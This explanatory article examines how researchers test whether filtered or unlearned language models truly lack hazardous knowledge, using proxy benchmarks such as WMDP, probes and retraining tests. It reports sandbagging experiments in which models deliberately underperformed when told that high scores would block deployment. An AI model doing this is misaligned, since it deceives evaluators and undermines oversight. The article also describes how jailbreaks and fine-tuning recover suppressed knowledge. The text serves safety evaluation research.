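# Measuring absent knowledge in filtered language models with proxy hazard benchmarks

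## Absent knowledge, suppressed knowledge and what a test score can show

A language model is a program that predicts text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most training happens in one long stage called pretraining, which adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens long. Fine-tuning is later training on a much smaller, chosen set of text. One common form, refusal training, teaches the model to decline certain requests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove.

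Some of that knowledge is unwelcome. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released recent models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Apart from refusal training, a developer who wants a model without certain knowledge has two main options. Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. In data filtering, the developer removes text on the subject from the training data and trains a model from scratch on the rest. The natural comparison for this filtered model is a baseline model, which is the same model trained on the unfiltered data.

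Checking whether filtering or unlearning has worked is awkward because a public test of weapons-making knowledge would itself be a hazard. Researchers therefore use proxy benchmarks, which are sets of harmless questions whose answers should track knowledge too dangerous to test in public. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions, is widely used. A filtered or unlearned model that scores near chance on such a benchmark appears to lack the hazardous knowledge. But the score is based only on the model's answers, and the safety claim is about what its weights contain.

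### Why a low score is ambiguous

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a harmless fact, that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, to distinguish absent knowledge from suppressed knowledge. Both can lead a model to pick the wrong year, such as 1949. If the knowledge is absent, the weights contain no trace of the correct date and would be the same, apart from training noise, if the true answer had been 1949. If it is suppressed, the weights contain the date, but a later stage of training keeps the model from giving it.

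The question format can also hide what a model has learned. A model that has learned the date may still be marked wrong because it writes a sentence where the scoring program expects a letter, or because it tends to choose the first option whatever the question. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found that 21.1% require a specific output format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. They recommend testing formatting separately, so that formatting errors are not mistaken for missing knowledge.

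A model may also score low because it underperforms on purpose, which is called sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two experiments. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might reveal dangerous information, and it did so on questions that it answered readily under control instructions. In the other, a model's instructions said it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. Its scores fell, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to do badly. Both experiments supplied the motive in the prompt, so they are evidence that models can sandbag, not that they commonly do. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, that a model may learn to recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour without anyone deliberately teaching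 it to. Sandbagging is an unlikely explanation for a low score from a small model trained only to predict text, but it is harder to dismiss for a large, heavily post-trained one.

### Safety training as a thin wrapper

Suppression deserves the most attention of these possibilities, because there is good evidence that fine-tuning usually leaves older abilities in place. The idea comes largely from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), who worked with small artificial models whose abilities they knew in advance. In one experiment, they wrote a program directly into a network's weights that counted how often a certain letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the network to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same amount. The network could do this by counting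 the old letter and adding a constant, without learning to count the new one.

Fine-tuning generally made shallow adjustments of this kind. If *f* is the original ability, the fine-tuned model typically computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* is a small transformation that Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, and *f* survives underneath. Deleting a few weights or neurons could bring back the old behaviour, and a simple classifier could still recover the old outputs from the network's internal state. When Jain and colleagues trained the model further on part of its original data, the ability returned after only a few steps. They found supporting results in language models trained on simple children's stories.

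These are toy models, and the finding is only that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying abilities. Work on full-sized models is consistent with it, though. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects results showing that as few as ten adversarial examples can undo a model's safety training, and that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Harmless data can have a similar effect. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) starts from the observation that fine-tuning on maths problems breaks a model's safety guardrails. Maths problems teach nothing about the forbidden subjects, so any facts about those subjects that the model then reveals must already have been in its weights.

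For Barez and colleagues, this fragility motivates filtering, because a model that never learned a subject has no knowledge of it to suppress. However, filtering does not guarantee that the knowledge is absent. A filter can miss documents, and Casper and colleagues cite work suggesting that models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of it. They also mention that filtering proved ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. A filtered model therefore needs testing as much as an unlearned one does.

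### Why it matters most when the weights are public

Suppression may be good enough for a model that runs only on its developer's own servers, because the developer can screen requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluators found it excessively sycophantic. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with over 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would stay in circulation.

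Anyone who has a model's weights can switch off any external filter and train the model further in private. If the dangerous knowledge is only suppressed, that training has to do little more than undo the suppression. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier attempts at tamper-resistant models consistently failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. If the knowledge is absent, the same person has to find the missing text and teach it to the model. That takes more work but is still possible, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The amount of work required is most of what a defender of public weights can hope to control. The issue also affects capable models, since the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

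### Multiple-choice proxies

Researchers can use multiple-choice proxies, open-ended probes and further training to tell these explanations apart. Multiple-choice proxies require the fewest resources, but their scores are easy to misread because a model with no relevant knowledge still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing.

The guessing correction removes that quarter. Let *k* be the share of questions the model knows and *a* its accuracy. It gets all the known questions right and, by luck, a quarter of the others, so

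a = k + (1 − k) / 4, which rearranges to k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75.

Suppose a quiz has 200 questions about the ferries of an invented island, such as which harbour the blue boat leaves from. A baseline model answers 140 correctly, an accuracy of 0.70. The formula gives k = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60, meaning 120 questions known and 20 of the remaining 80 guessed correctly. A filtered model answers 62 correctly, an accuracy of 0.31. Its k is 0.08, meaning 16 questions known and 46 of the remaining 184 guessed correctly. Raw accuracy falls by 56%, while the share known falls by 87%.

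The formula assumes that the model guesses blindly whenever it does not know the answer. If the model can instead rule out two silly options on every question, it will score 50% without knowing a single answer, and the formula will credit it with knowing a third of them. Ruling out silly options is arguably a kind of partial knowledge, but real benchmarks also contain cruder clues. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on the biology part of WMDP yields 46%. The formula would count 28% of the questions as known, even though this method does not require reading them.

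A test score can also understate a model's knowledge. A model that favors answers based on a popular misconception may score below 25%, which makes *k* negative. A model that always answers A will score about 25% on a quiz whose correct answers are evenly spread across the options, however much knowledge it has.

A weak baseline causes a different problem, called the floor effect. When the baseline already scores close to chance, the test can reveal little about what a filter removed. Similarly, a calculus exam can't distinguish six-year-olds who have learned to count from those who haven't, because both groups fail completely. On the ferry quiz, suppose the baseline gets only 56 questions right, or 28%. Its estimated knowledge after the correction is 4%. Removing every trace of the subject would lower its score by six marks on average, but luck alone typically moves a score on 200 such questions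 by about six marks. A filter that worked perfectly and one that did nothing could therefore easily produce the same result.

These difficulties are problems of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A driving-theory test is good evidence that someone knows the road signs but poor evidence that they can reverse into a parking space. Anyone using a proxy benchmark has to defend two inferences, the first from the score to knowledge of the subject tested and the second from that knowledge to the dangerous capability. Shortcuts and formatting problems weaken the first inference, while the second depends on how well the harmless questions stand in for the hazardous ones. Benchmark builders often leave out this kind of argument. Of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% presented evidence for their benchmark's construct validity, and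 only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

In principle, a score well above chance on questions without shortcuts shows that the knowledge is not completely absent. If a model scores low but handles the same format well on other subjects, a formatting failure is unlikely. However, a low score, corrected or not, cannot distinguish absent knowledge from suppressed knowledge, because *k* measures only the knowledge the model shows.

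### Open-ended probes

Asking the question without options removes the 25% chance of guessing correctly among four options, along with any clues the options give. A model is very unlikely to guess the name of a fictional captain's dog, so a correct answer is strong evidence that its weights contain the name, while a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that they don't.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more models know than their output probabilities indicate. The researchers asked three open-weight models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a candidate answer was correct. They scored knowledge by pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting the share of pairs in which the right answer ranked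 higher. Ranking answers with the classifier gave higher scores than any ranking based on output probabilities, by 40% on average in relative terms, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Nobody had tried to suppress these facts, so a model can fail to output knowledge it contains even without safety training on the subject. The implications for misuse are limited, however, because when the model had not produced the correct answer, Gekhman and colleagues had to supply it before the classifier could rank it. A person who did not already know the answer could not have obtained it this way.

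Failing to find knowledge in a model's internal activity does not prove that the knowledge is absent either. Deeb and Roger point out that simple classifiers recover little from models treated with a leading unlearning method, although jailbreaks (prompts built to get round safeguards) still extract the knowledge. Open-ended probes have no list of options, so shortcuts in such a list cannot explain their results. When they succeed, they also rule out absence, but they cannot by themselves rule out suppression.

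### Further training

The remaining approach is to change the weights and test whether the knowledge returns. Benign fine-tuning does this with unrelated text, which cannot teach the removed facts. If scores on the removed subject rise, and the model has not just become better at taking the test, the knowledge was already present. Unchanged scores do not show that the knowledge is absent, because the suppression may have withstood the fine-tuning.

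Adversarial fine-tuning uses text from the removed subject itself. It is a harsher test, but its results are harder to interpret because the training may itself teach the facts. If the ferry scores recover after a hundred steps, the model may have recovered suppressed knowledge or quickly learned the facts anew. Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed has no reliable baseline for telling these apart, and that some safeguards work by slowing fine-tuning, which could be mistaken for absent knowledge. They propose retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others that cannot be inferred from them. A filtered model can also serve as a baseline, because its relearning speed approximates that of a model that never saw the material, provided the filter removed it.

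If the knowledge does not return after extensive further training, that result can rule out any suppression that this much training would have lifted. If the training included questions in the test's format, the result is also evidence against a formatting failure, because the model has practised that format.

### Why a failed search gives only an upper limit

A test can show that a model has some knowledge, but a test that finds none can at best set an upper limit on how much the model has. This is partly for statistical reasons. If a model scores exactly 25% on 1,000 four-option questions, sampling error means its true accuracy could be about 27.7% (the top of the usual 95% interval). After correcting for guessing, that would mean it knows the answers to nearly 4% of the questions. Adding questions lowers the limit, but no finite number brings it to zero.

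The limit also applies only to knowledge that the method could have reached. A limit based on multiple-choice questions therefore does not cover what a determined person could extract by retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge a similar restriction on their own attacks on filtered models, which give only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour. Other forms of tampering, they say, would probably extract more.

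## The WMDP benchmark and its check against more sensitive questions

A low score puts an upper limit only on what a model knows about the material tested. The experts who chose WMDP's material needed questions close enough to weapons knowledge to be informative without being too sensitive to publish.

When the WMDP benchmark came out in March 2024, AI companies and government institutes were already testing models for weapons-related knowledge, but mostly in private. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, objected that outside researchers could not use private tests to develop or compare ways of reducing the risk. They also objected that each test covered only a few routes to harm, so a model could score poorly on all of them and still help someone who took another route. Their public benchmark was meant both to measure hazardous knowledge and to give unlearning researchers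 a common target.

Li and colleagues mainly had closed models in mind. A company that runs a model on its own servers can let customers fine-tune it, then apply unlearning just before deploying it. Filtering happens before pretraining, so it cannot remove anything that customers add later. O'Brien and colleagues later used WMDP's biology questions on open-weight models trained on filtered data. Evidence that WMDP works as a proxy for closed models with unlearning does not necessarily apply to these models.

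### How the experts wrote the questions

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a total cost of more than $200,000. For each field, they began with a threat model, an account of the steps an attacker would take and the points at which a language model might help. The biology threat model covers conceiving a threat, then designing, building and testing it. The cybersecurity one has four stages, from gathering information about a target to acting inside a compromised system, and the chemistry one runs from obtaining materials to using the product. They then wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer at those steps. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. Most of the questions concern offensive knowledge, because removing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, would make a language model less useful to people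 who protect against attacks.

The questions are not spread evenly across the steps. About 62% of the 1,987 current cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing to exploit them, which Li and colleagues regard as often the hardest part of an attack. Only 20 concern reconnaissance. In chemistry, 127 of the 408 questions test general knowledge of the materials. A model's overall accuracy therefore depends on how many questions the experts wrote about each step, which need not match how much that step contributes to the danger.

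The experts avoided printing dangerous information by asking about its precursors, neighbours and components. Suppose the island from the ferry quiz has a secret recipe for its festival cake, and the islanders want to test whether a model knows it without revealing any of it. A precursor question might ask how to make the sourdough the recipe starts with. A neighbour question might ask about a similar cake with a published recipe. A component question might ask how to make an ordinary sugar glaze, which the festival cake also needs.

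WMDP's precursor questions cover research that more dangerous work builds on, and Li and colleagues expect a model that unlearns this research to lose much of its knowledge of the more dangerous work too. Neighbour questions come from topics that range from harmless to highly sensitive, and they fall near the sensitive end. Component questions cover parts that a weapon needs, mainly those with few peaceful uses.

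WMDP's proxy questions cover prerequisites for hazardous knowledge, components of it, and neighbouring topics. These differ in how strongly they are linked to the hazardous knowledge. A model that lacks a prerequisite probably could not work out the hazardous information, but it could still have memorised it word for word. A missing component matters only if it can't be looked up. Neighbouring topics have the weakest link, because it relies on the same documents covering both topics. If a filter removed the documents on the neighbouring topic but missed one containing the hazardous information, the model could fail the neighbouring question and still know that information.

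Despite this indirect approach, experts flagged some draft questions as sensitive, and the team dropped them immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists examined every question in those fields. Outside lawyers helped check the release against US export controls. Li and colleagues had also restricted the biology questions to areas they thought they could disclose without adding much risk. These precautions were sensible, but they mean that the benchmark covers the most dangerous information least.

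### Why the number of questions varies

WMDP had 4,157 questions at launch, which is the number given in the full paper. The current public release has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

The difference comes from a revision on 23 April 2024. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the project, explains the changes on its code page, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The maintainers corrected formatting faults and removed cybersecurity questions that were too long to run conveniently, along with biology questions that had too little potential for misuse. They credited people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for their help.

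The full paper's text still gives the old total, but its breakdown by category adds up to the new one. The abstract that Li and colleagues published with the conference version in July 2024 gives 3,668 questions. Later users work with the smaller set. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026), a study of unlearning, lists the same totals for the three fields, and Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-made version of the test, also has 3,668 questions.

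The revision removed 489 questions, about 12% of the set, so scores from before and after it are not strictly comparable. It also shows that some biology questions were poor proxies for anything hazardous, despite being written by experts and double-checked.

### The check against 122 withheld questions

During screening, Li and colleagues found 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. They reasoned that if WMDP is a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge, a model's accuracy on the public biology questions should match its accuracy on the withheld ones.

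*The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning* tested Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, before and after unlearning with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method from the same paper that disrupts a model's internal activity on text about the chosen subject. The scoring program counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Because this didn't require a written reply, a model could not lower its score simply by declining to respond.

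Accuracy on the two sets was similar before and after unlearning. On the public biology questions, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. With the guessing correction, the share of questions it could answer fell from about 52% to about 8%. The paper shows the scores on the withheld set only in a chart and describes them as similar.

Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous biology knowledge, and there is a fair case for this. Specialists judged the withheld questions too sensitive to release, so those questions are closer to the real target than anything in the public set. The results could also have counted against the conclusion, if the original model had done well on the public questions but not the withheld ones, or if unlearning had removed only the knowledge that the public questions cover. RMU did not train on the questions either,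 so it did not simply teach the model to fail particular items. Many of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed have much less evidence to support them.

Still, the check used only two versions of one model. The original Zephyr-7B shows a good deal of biology knowledge and the unlearned version shows very little, so any two tests of roughly the same subject will tend to agree about them. A better check would include models with intermediate scores, or models that had lost knowledge of some topics but not others, to see whether scores on the two question sets still rose and fell together.

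RMU also damages knowledge outside its target. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the introductory virology section of MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. Li and colleagues count this loss as an unwanted side effect. Scores on an ordinary virology exam would also have fallen along with scores on the withheld questions, even though such an exam is not a good measure of weapons knowledge. Some of the agreement between the public and withheld sets may therefore reflect how broadly RMU removes knowledge.

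The withheld set is also small, at 122 questions, so sampling error alone gives a score near 31% a margin of about eight percentage points either way. After correcting for guessing, a model with that score could know anywhere from none to nearly a fifth of the withheld answers. So the two sets could produce similar accuracy even if the model's knowledge of them differed considerably.

The two sets also have too much in common to check each other fully. The same project produced both, from the same threat models and in the same four-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues found that correct answers in the public set tend to be longer than wrong ones, and the withheld questions probably have the same flaw. A model could then score similarly on both for reasons unrelated to biology. The unlearning data also included the scientific papers behind the public questions. Some of the withheld questions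 may come from those papers too, in which case RMU trained directly on their source material. Open-ended questions written by a separate team and based on different papers would be a more independent test.

The check also covers only biology, so the cybersecurity and chemistry questions have no equivalent support, and it includes no filtered models. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues cite it as showing that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of helping with malicious use. That claim is too strong, because the check compares one set of multiple-choice questions with another and does not measure what anyone could do with the answers. It is defensible to treat WMDP as a reasonable proxy for more sensitive knowledge in unaltered models, but the support is much weaker for a model from which someone has deliberately removed part of the subject.

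### Why low and high scores mean different things

Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They don't take a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

Few people would dispute the claim about high scores, since a multiple-choice test leaves out most of the practical skills involved. The claim about low scores is more contestable. It also matters more, because Li and colleagues suggest that a WMDP score above some threshold could trigger a fuller evaluation, such as testing by biosecurity experts. A harmless model with a high score would then take up some of the experts' time, but a dangerous model with a low score would go unexamined.

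Concluding from a low score that a model cannot help assumes that any model able to help would score well. This is true only if the questions cover the necessary knowledge, or material that models with that knowledge rarely lack. WMDP deliberately omits the most sensitive material, so it depends heavily on the second condition. Its questions are also fixed, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot anticipate new threats.

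The link between tested and untested knowledge must also hold after the removal. In an ordinary model, the two tend to go together because the model learns both from the same kinds of text, but filtering and unlearning can remove more of one than the other. Li and colleagues note that many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A developer who removed those papers and little else would lower the score by more than the model's knowledge of the wider subject. This could happen unintentionally whenever a filter recognises the style of research papers better than that of forum posts or lecture notes.

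The 122-question check provides little reassurance that models with low public scores also do poorly on the withheld questions. Only the unlearned Zephyr-7B had a low public score, and its score on the withheld questions was about as low or lower. One model would be weak evidence even if it had been picked at random from all low-scoring models, which it was not. If half of those models did well on the withheld questions, a single random pick would still miss them half the time.

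A low score must also reflect what the weights contain, not only what the model outputs. Li and colleagues make their claim mainly about closed models, whose users see only the outputs, and even there a jailbreak might recover suppressed knowledge. For a model with public weights, the claim holds only if the knowledge is absent, which a WMDP score alone cannot establish. The missing knowledge must also be hard to supply from outside. A model that lacks a fact may still be able to help if it can search the web or if the user pastes in the relevant paper.

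A low score is little evidence that knowledge is absent unless a comparable model with that knowledge would score high. Scores for the original models that Li and colleagues tested, and for OpenAI's GPT-4, could fall much further in biology than in cybersecurity. The figures in brackets are the shares of questions known, after correcting for guessing.

| Model before unlearning | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
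|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% (52%) | 44.0% (25%) | 45.8% (28%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% (66%) | 52.0% (36%) | 55.2% (40%) |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% (67%) | 49.7% (33%) | 58.6% (45%) |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% (76%) | 55.3% (40%) | 64.7% (53%) |

A score of 30% in biology would be striking for any of these models. In cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B starts only 19 points above chance, so the same score is weaker evidence of what a removal method achieved. Scores also depend on a model's general ability, so a small model may score low on all three parts even if no one has removed anything from it.

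Li and colleagues recognise much of this. They warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning, and suggest that open-ended conversations may be a better way to test future models.

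## Unlearned models that scored near chance but still held the facts

Li and colleagues' warning about a false sense of safety also applied to their own unlearning method. In the first version of their paper, they called the method CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning) and reported that it lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3% for Zephyr-7B and from 76.3% to 30.9% for the larger Yi-34B. After the guessing correction, the share of questions answered from knowledge fell from about 54% to about 6% for Zephyr-7B and from about 68% to about 8% for Yi-34B.

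Later versions rename CUT to RMU and give slightly different scores, including the fall from 63.7% to 31.2% for Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues designed CUT to steer a model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a novice. They then found that the direction hardly mattered and that CUT worked by making the activity much larger, so RMU steers the activity in a random direction.

RMU fine-tunes the model with two goals. On hazardous text, it pushes the activations in one chosen layer towards a fixed random pattern that later layers can make little use of. On ordinary encyclopedia text, it tries to keep those activations close to their original values. Neither goal requires the model to lose any particular fact.

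*SHRED* (2026), a later study of unlearning, offers a hint that RMU acts on a subject as a whole. For more than half of WMDP's cybersecurity questions, no keyword from the correct answer appears in the text that Li and colleagues supplied for unlearning. RMU still lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. A method that deleted facts one at a time is unlikely to have removed facts missing from that text. The keyword count is crude, though, because it ignores short words.

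### Why the failed probes proved little

A model might hold more knowledge than its answers reveal, so Li and colleagues also used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity. They trained the probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that RMU does more than superficially mask the knowledge.

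An automated search for jailbreaks gave similar results. It quickly got the original Yi-34B to answer one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, but after more than seven hours the unlearned version still produced gibberish. In a public announcement, Li and colleagues stated without qualification that jailbreaks could not extract hazardous knowledge from the unlearned model.

However, a probe can read only what the network computes while processing a question. RMU garbles that computation partway through, so later layers may never produce the answer, even if the weights that would normally produce it are intact. Deeb and Roger cite successful jailbreaks as evidence against the probe results. Those jailbreaks were written by hand, and RMU models had resisted many automated ones.

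Li and colleagues themselves wrote that RMU, which changes only three layers, perhaps obscures knowledge more than it removes it. In an appendix, they applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr-7B is based, and then trained the result further on the cybersecurity text they had used for unlearning. Its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions recovered. They considered this outside the scope of their work, which concerned closed models. As with any adversarial fine-tuning, it is unclear whether the knowledge had survived unlearning or the model relearned it from the text.

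### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this ambiguity. It has five steps:

1. They choose facts that the model knows and that are independent, meaning that nobody could work out one of them from the rest.
2. They split the facts at random into two sets, T and V.
3. They apply the unlearning method to both sets.
4. They train the unlearned model further on T alone.
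5. They measure its accuracy on V.

Suppose the ferry island has ten captains, each with a dog, and a model has learned all ten dogs' names. After unlearning, it no longer gives the right names. The islanders then train it on eight of the pairs, such as Captain Orrel and Biscuit, and ask about the other two. The eight pairs don't reveal that Captain Wick's dog is Marmalade, so a model that had never learned this could only guess. If the retrained model answers such questions correctly far more often than chance, the names must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

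Training on eight of the pairs can help with the other two because the unlearning covered all ten. If the unlearning gave the model a general tendency to fail on questions about captains' dogs, training on the eight may remove that tendency for the other two as well. If it erased the names, training on the eight won't restore the other two.

The argument fails if the facts are connected. If the captains had named their dogs in alphabetical order of their home harbours, knowing eight names would narrow down the other two. The facts are also connected if T includes "Who owns Marmalade?" and V includes "What is the name of Captain Wick's dog?"

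Deeb and Roger base the test on a formal definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has fully removed the information if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Y is random because the definition compares worlds in which the answer differs. If Captain Wick's dog was equally likely to be named Marmalade or Pepper, the answer amounts to one bit of information. The weights contain the whole bit if they reveal the name, and none of it if no analysis of them could predict the name better than chance. The definition only suits answers that are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge.

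Measuring this mutual information directly would mean repeating the original training many times with different answers, which is impractical for a large model. Deeb and Roger therefore use accuracy on V as a stand-in. High accuracy means the mutual information is high, but accuracy near chance means only that it is probably low.

They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after training on T.

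Both models receive the extra training, so practice with the question format can help either of them. However, the formula doesn't correct for guessing. If, after training on T, the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model scores 72%, the recovery rate is 90%. With a correction for guessing, the unlearned model knows about 85% as much as the original. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which would still give it a recovery rate of 31%.

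### How much came back

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Three question sets covered facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, MMLU questions regrouped into categories with little in common, and a reduced version of WMDP. Many questions in the full WMDP draw on the same information or test a skill, so Deeb and Roger cut its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. In each run, T had 628 questions and V had 157, and they averaged the results over two choices of V.

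Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. Gradient difference trains a model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text while staying good at predicting other text. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell by no more than 5%.

RMU and gradient difference clearly lowered accuracy on the unwanted facts, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After further training on T, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets, so most of the information had stayed in the weights.

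Accuracy on the historical dates was still high after retraining, even when Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept had dropped to 25%. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, so their original result was not due to a failure to reproduce some detail of the method.

The WMDP figure is less reliable than the one for dates. O'Brien and colleagues found that the longest answer is right on 46% of WMDP-Bio questions, so training on T could teach a model to pick long answers. If the original model scored 64%, always picking the longest answer would give a recovery rate of about 72%. Length gives no clue on the date questions, since every option is a year, and the recovery rate there was also at least 88%.

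### Facts added by fine-tuning

A fourth question set gave a different result. Deeb and Roger invented people with random years of birth and fine-tuned the model on these facts before unlearning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25%, so those two methods seem to have removed most of the information.

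Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. They are cautious about the finding because it rests on one dataset, and an earlier version of that dataset gave the opposite result. In that version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. They noticed the mistake only after a reviewer asked about duplicates.

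Later work supports the corrected result. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) studied models that handle images as well as text, comparing real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones. Knowledge of the invented items, which the models had learned through fine-tuning, collapsed much faster under unlearning than knowledge from pretraining. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models tend to lose fine-tuned knowledge whenever they train on something else. Some of the loss that researchers credit to unlearning may therefore be ordinary forgetting.

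Invented facts are convenient to study. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), most studies of unlearning in language models fine-tune a model on controlled data and then try to remove what it learned. Hazardous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, so success in these studies probably overstates how well the same methods would remove it.

### Relearning time needs a yardstick

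Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed has no reliable baseline to compare it with. Suppose a model relearns the ferry timetable in 100 steps. If a model that had never seen the timetable would need 110 steps, almost nothing had survived, but if it would need 5,000, most of the timetable was probably still in the weights.

Deeb and Roger's own test does not depend on speed. They applied it to RepNoise, a safeguard meant to make fine-tuning harder, and recovered accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

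A filtered model would supply the missing comparison. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes this as the traditional gold standard for unlearning, but too expensive for modern language models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In one experiment, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two models' outputs were almost identical on text in both languages.

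When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights only to imitate the English-only one, learned Korean at close to the English-only model's speed. An experiment with arithmetic showed the same pattern. Two models can therefore give practically the same outputs while one retains far more of a removed ability, and no test based only on those outputs could tell them apart. The experiments used tiny models and broad skills, so the size of the gap may not carry over to scattered facts in a large model.

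### Recovery after unrelated training

Benign fine-tuning can also bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio after RMU. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples on other subjects raised its score to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. So few examples could not have taught the model the answers to hundreds of biology questions.

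Newer methods show a similar weakness. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) presents a technique for making a model forget everything outside a chosen field. After a little fine-tuning on general instructions, attacks meant to draw out harmful replies succeeded about 40% of the time. The paper concludes that the technique suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them.

*BLUR* (2025) tested three other unlearning methods and found that even barely relevant text brought back some of the original answers, and closely related text brought back more. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) likewise found that training on the removed subject undid more of the unlearning than training on unrelated tasks did. Some of the extra recovery may be new learning.

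Tests that don't retrain the model can miss knowledge that retraining would restore. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes an unlearned version of Yi-6B that regained its performance only through retraining, not through prompting, jailbreaks or compression of its weights. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) criticises benchmarks such as WMDP for relying on direct, isolated questions, which cannot distinguish forgetting from suppression.

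### Errors in both directions

Retraining tests can also make unlearning look less effective than it is. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on questions about some invented authors and tested it on questions about others. Phi-1.5 was created before these authors were invented, so its earlier training could not have covered them. Its accuracy on the held-out questions still improved significantly. The questions evidently shared patterns that let the model answer more accurately without having learned the facts, and someone running a retraining test could mistake this improvement for recovered knowledge.

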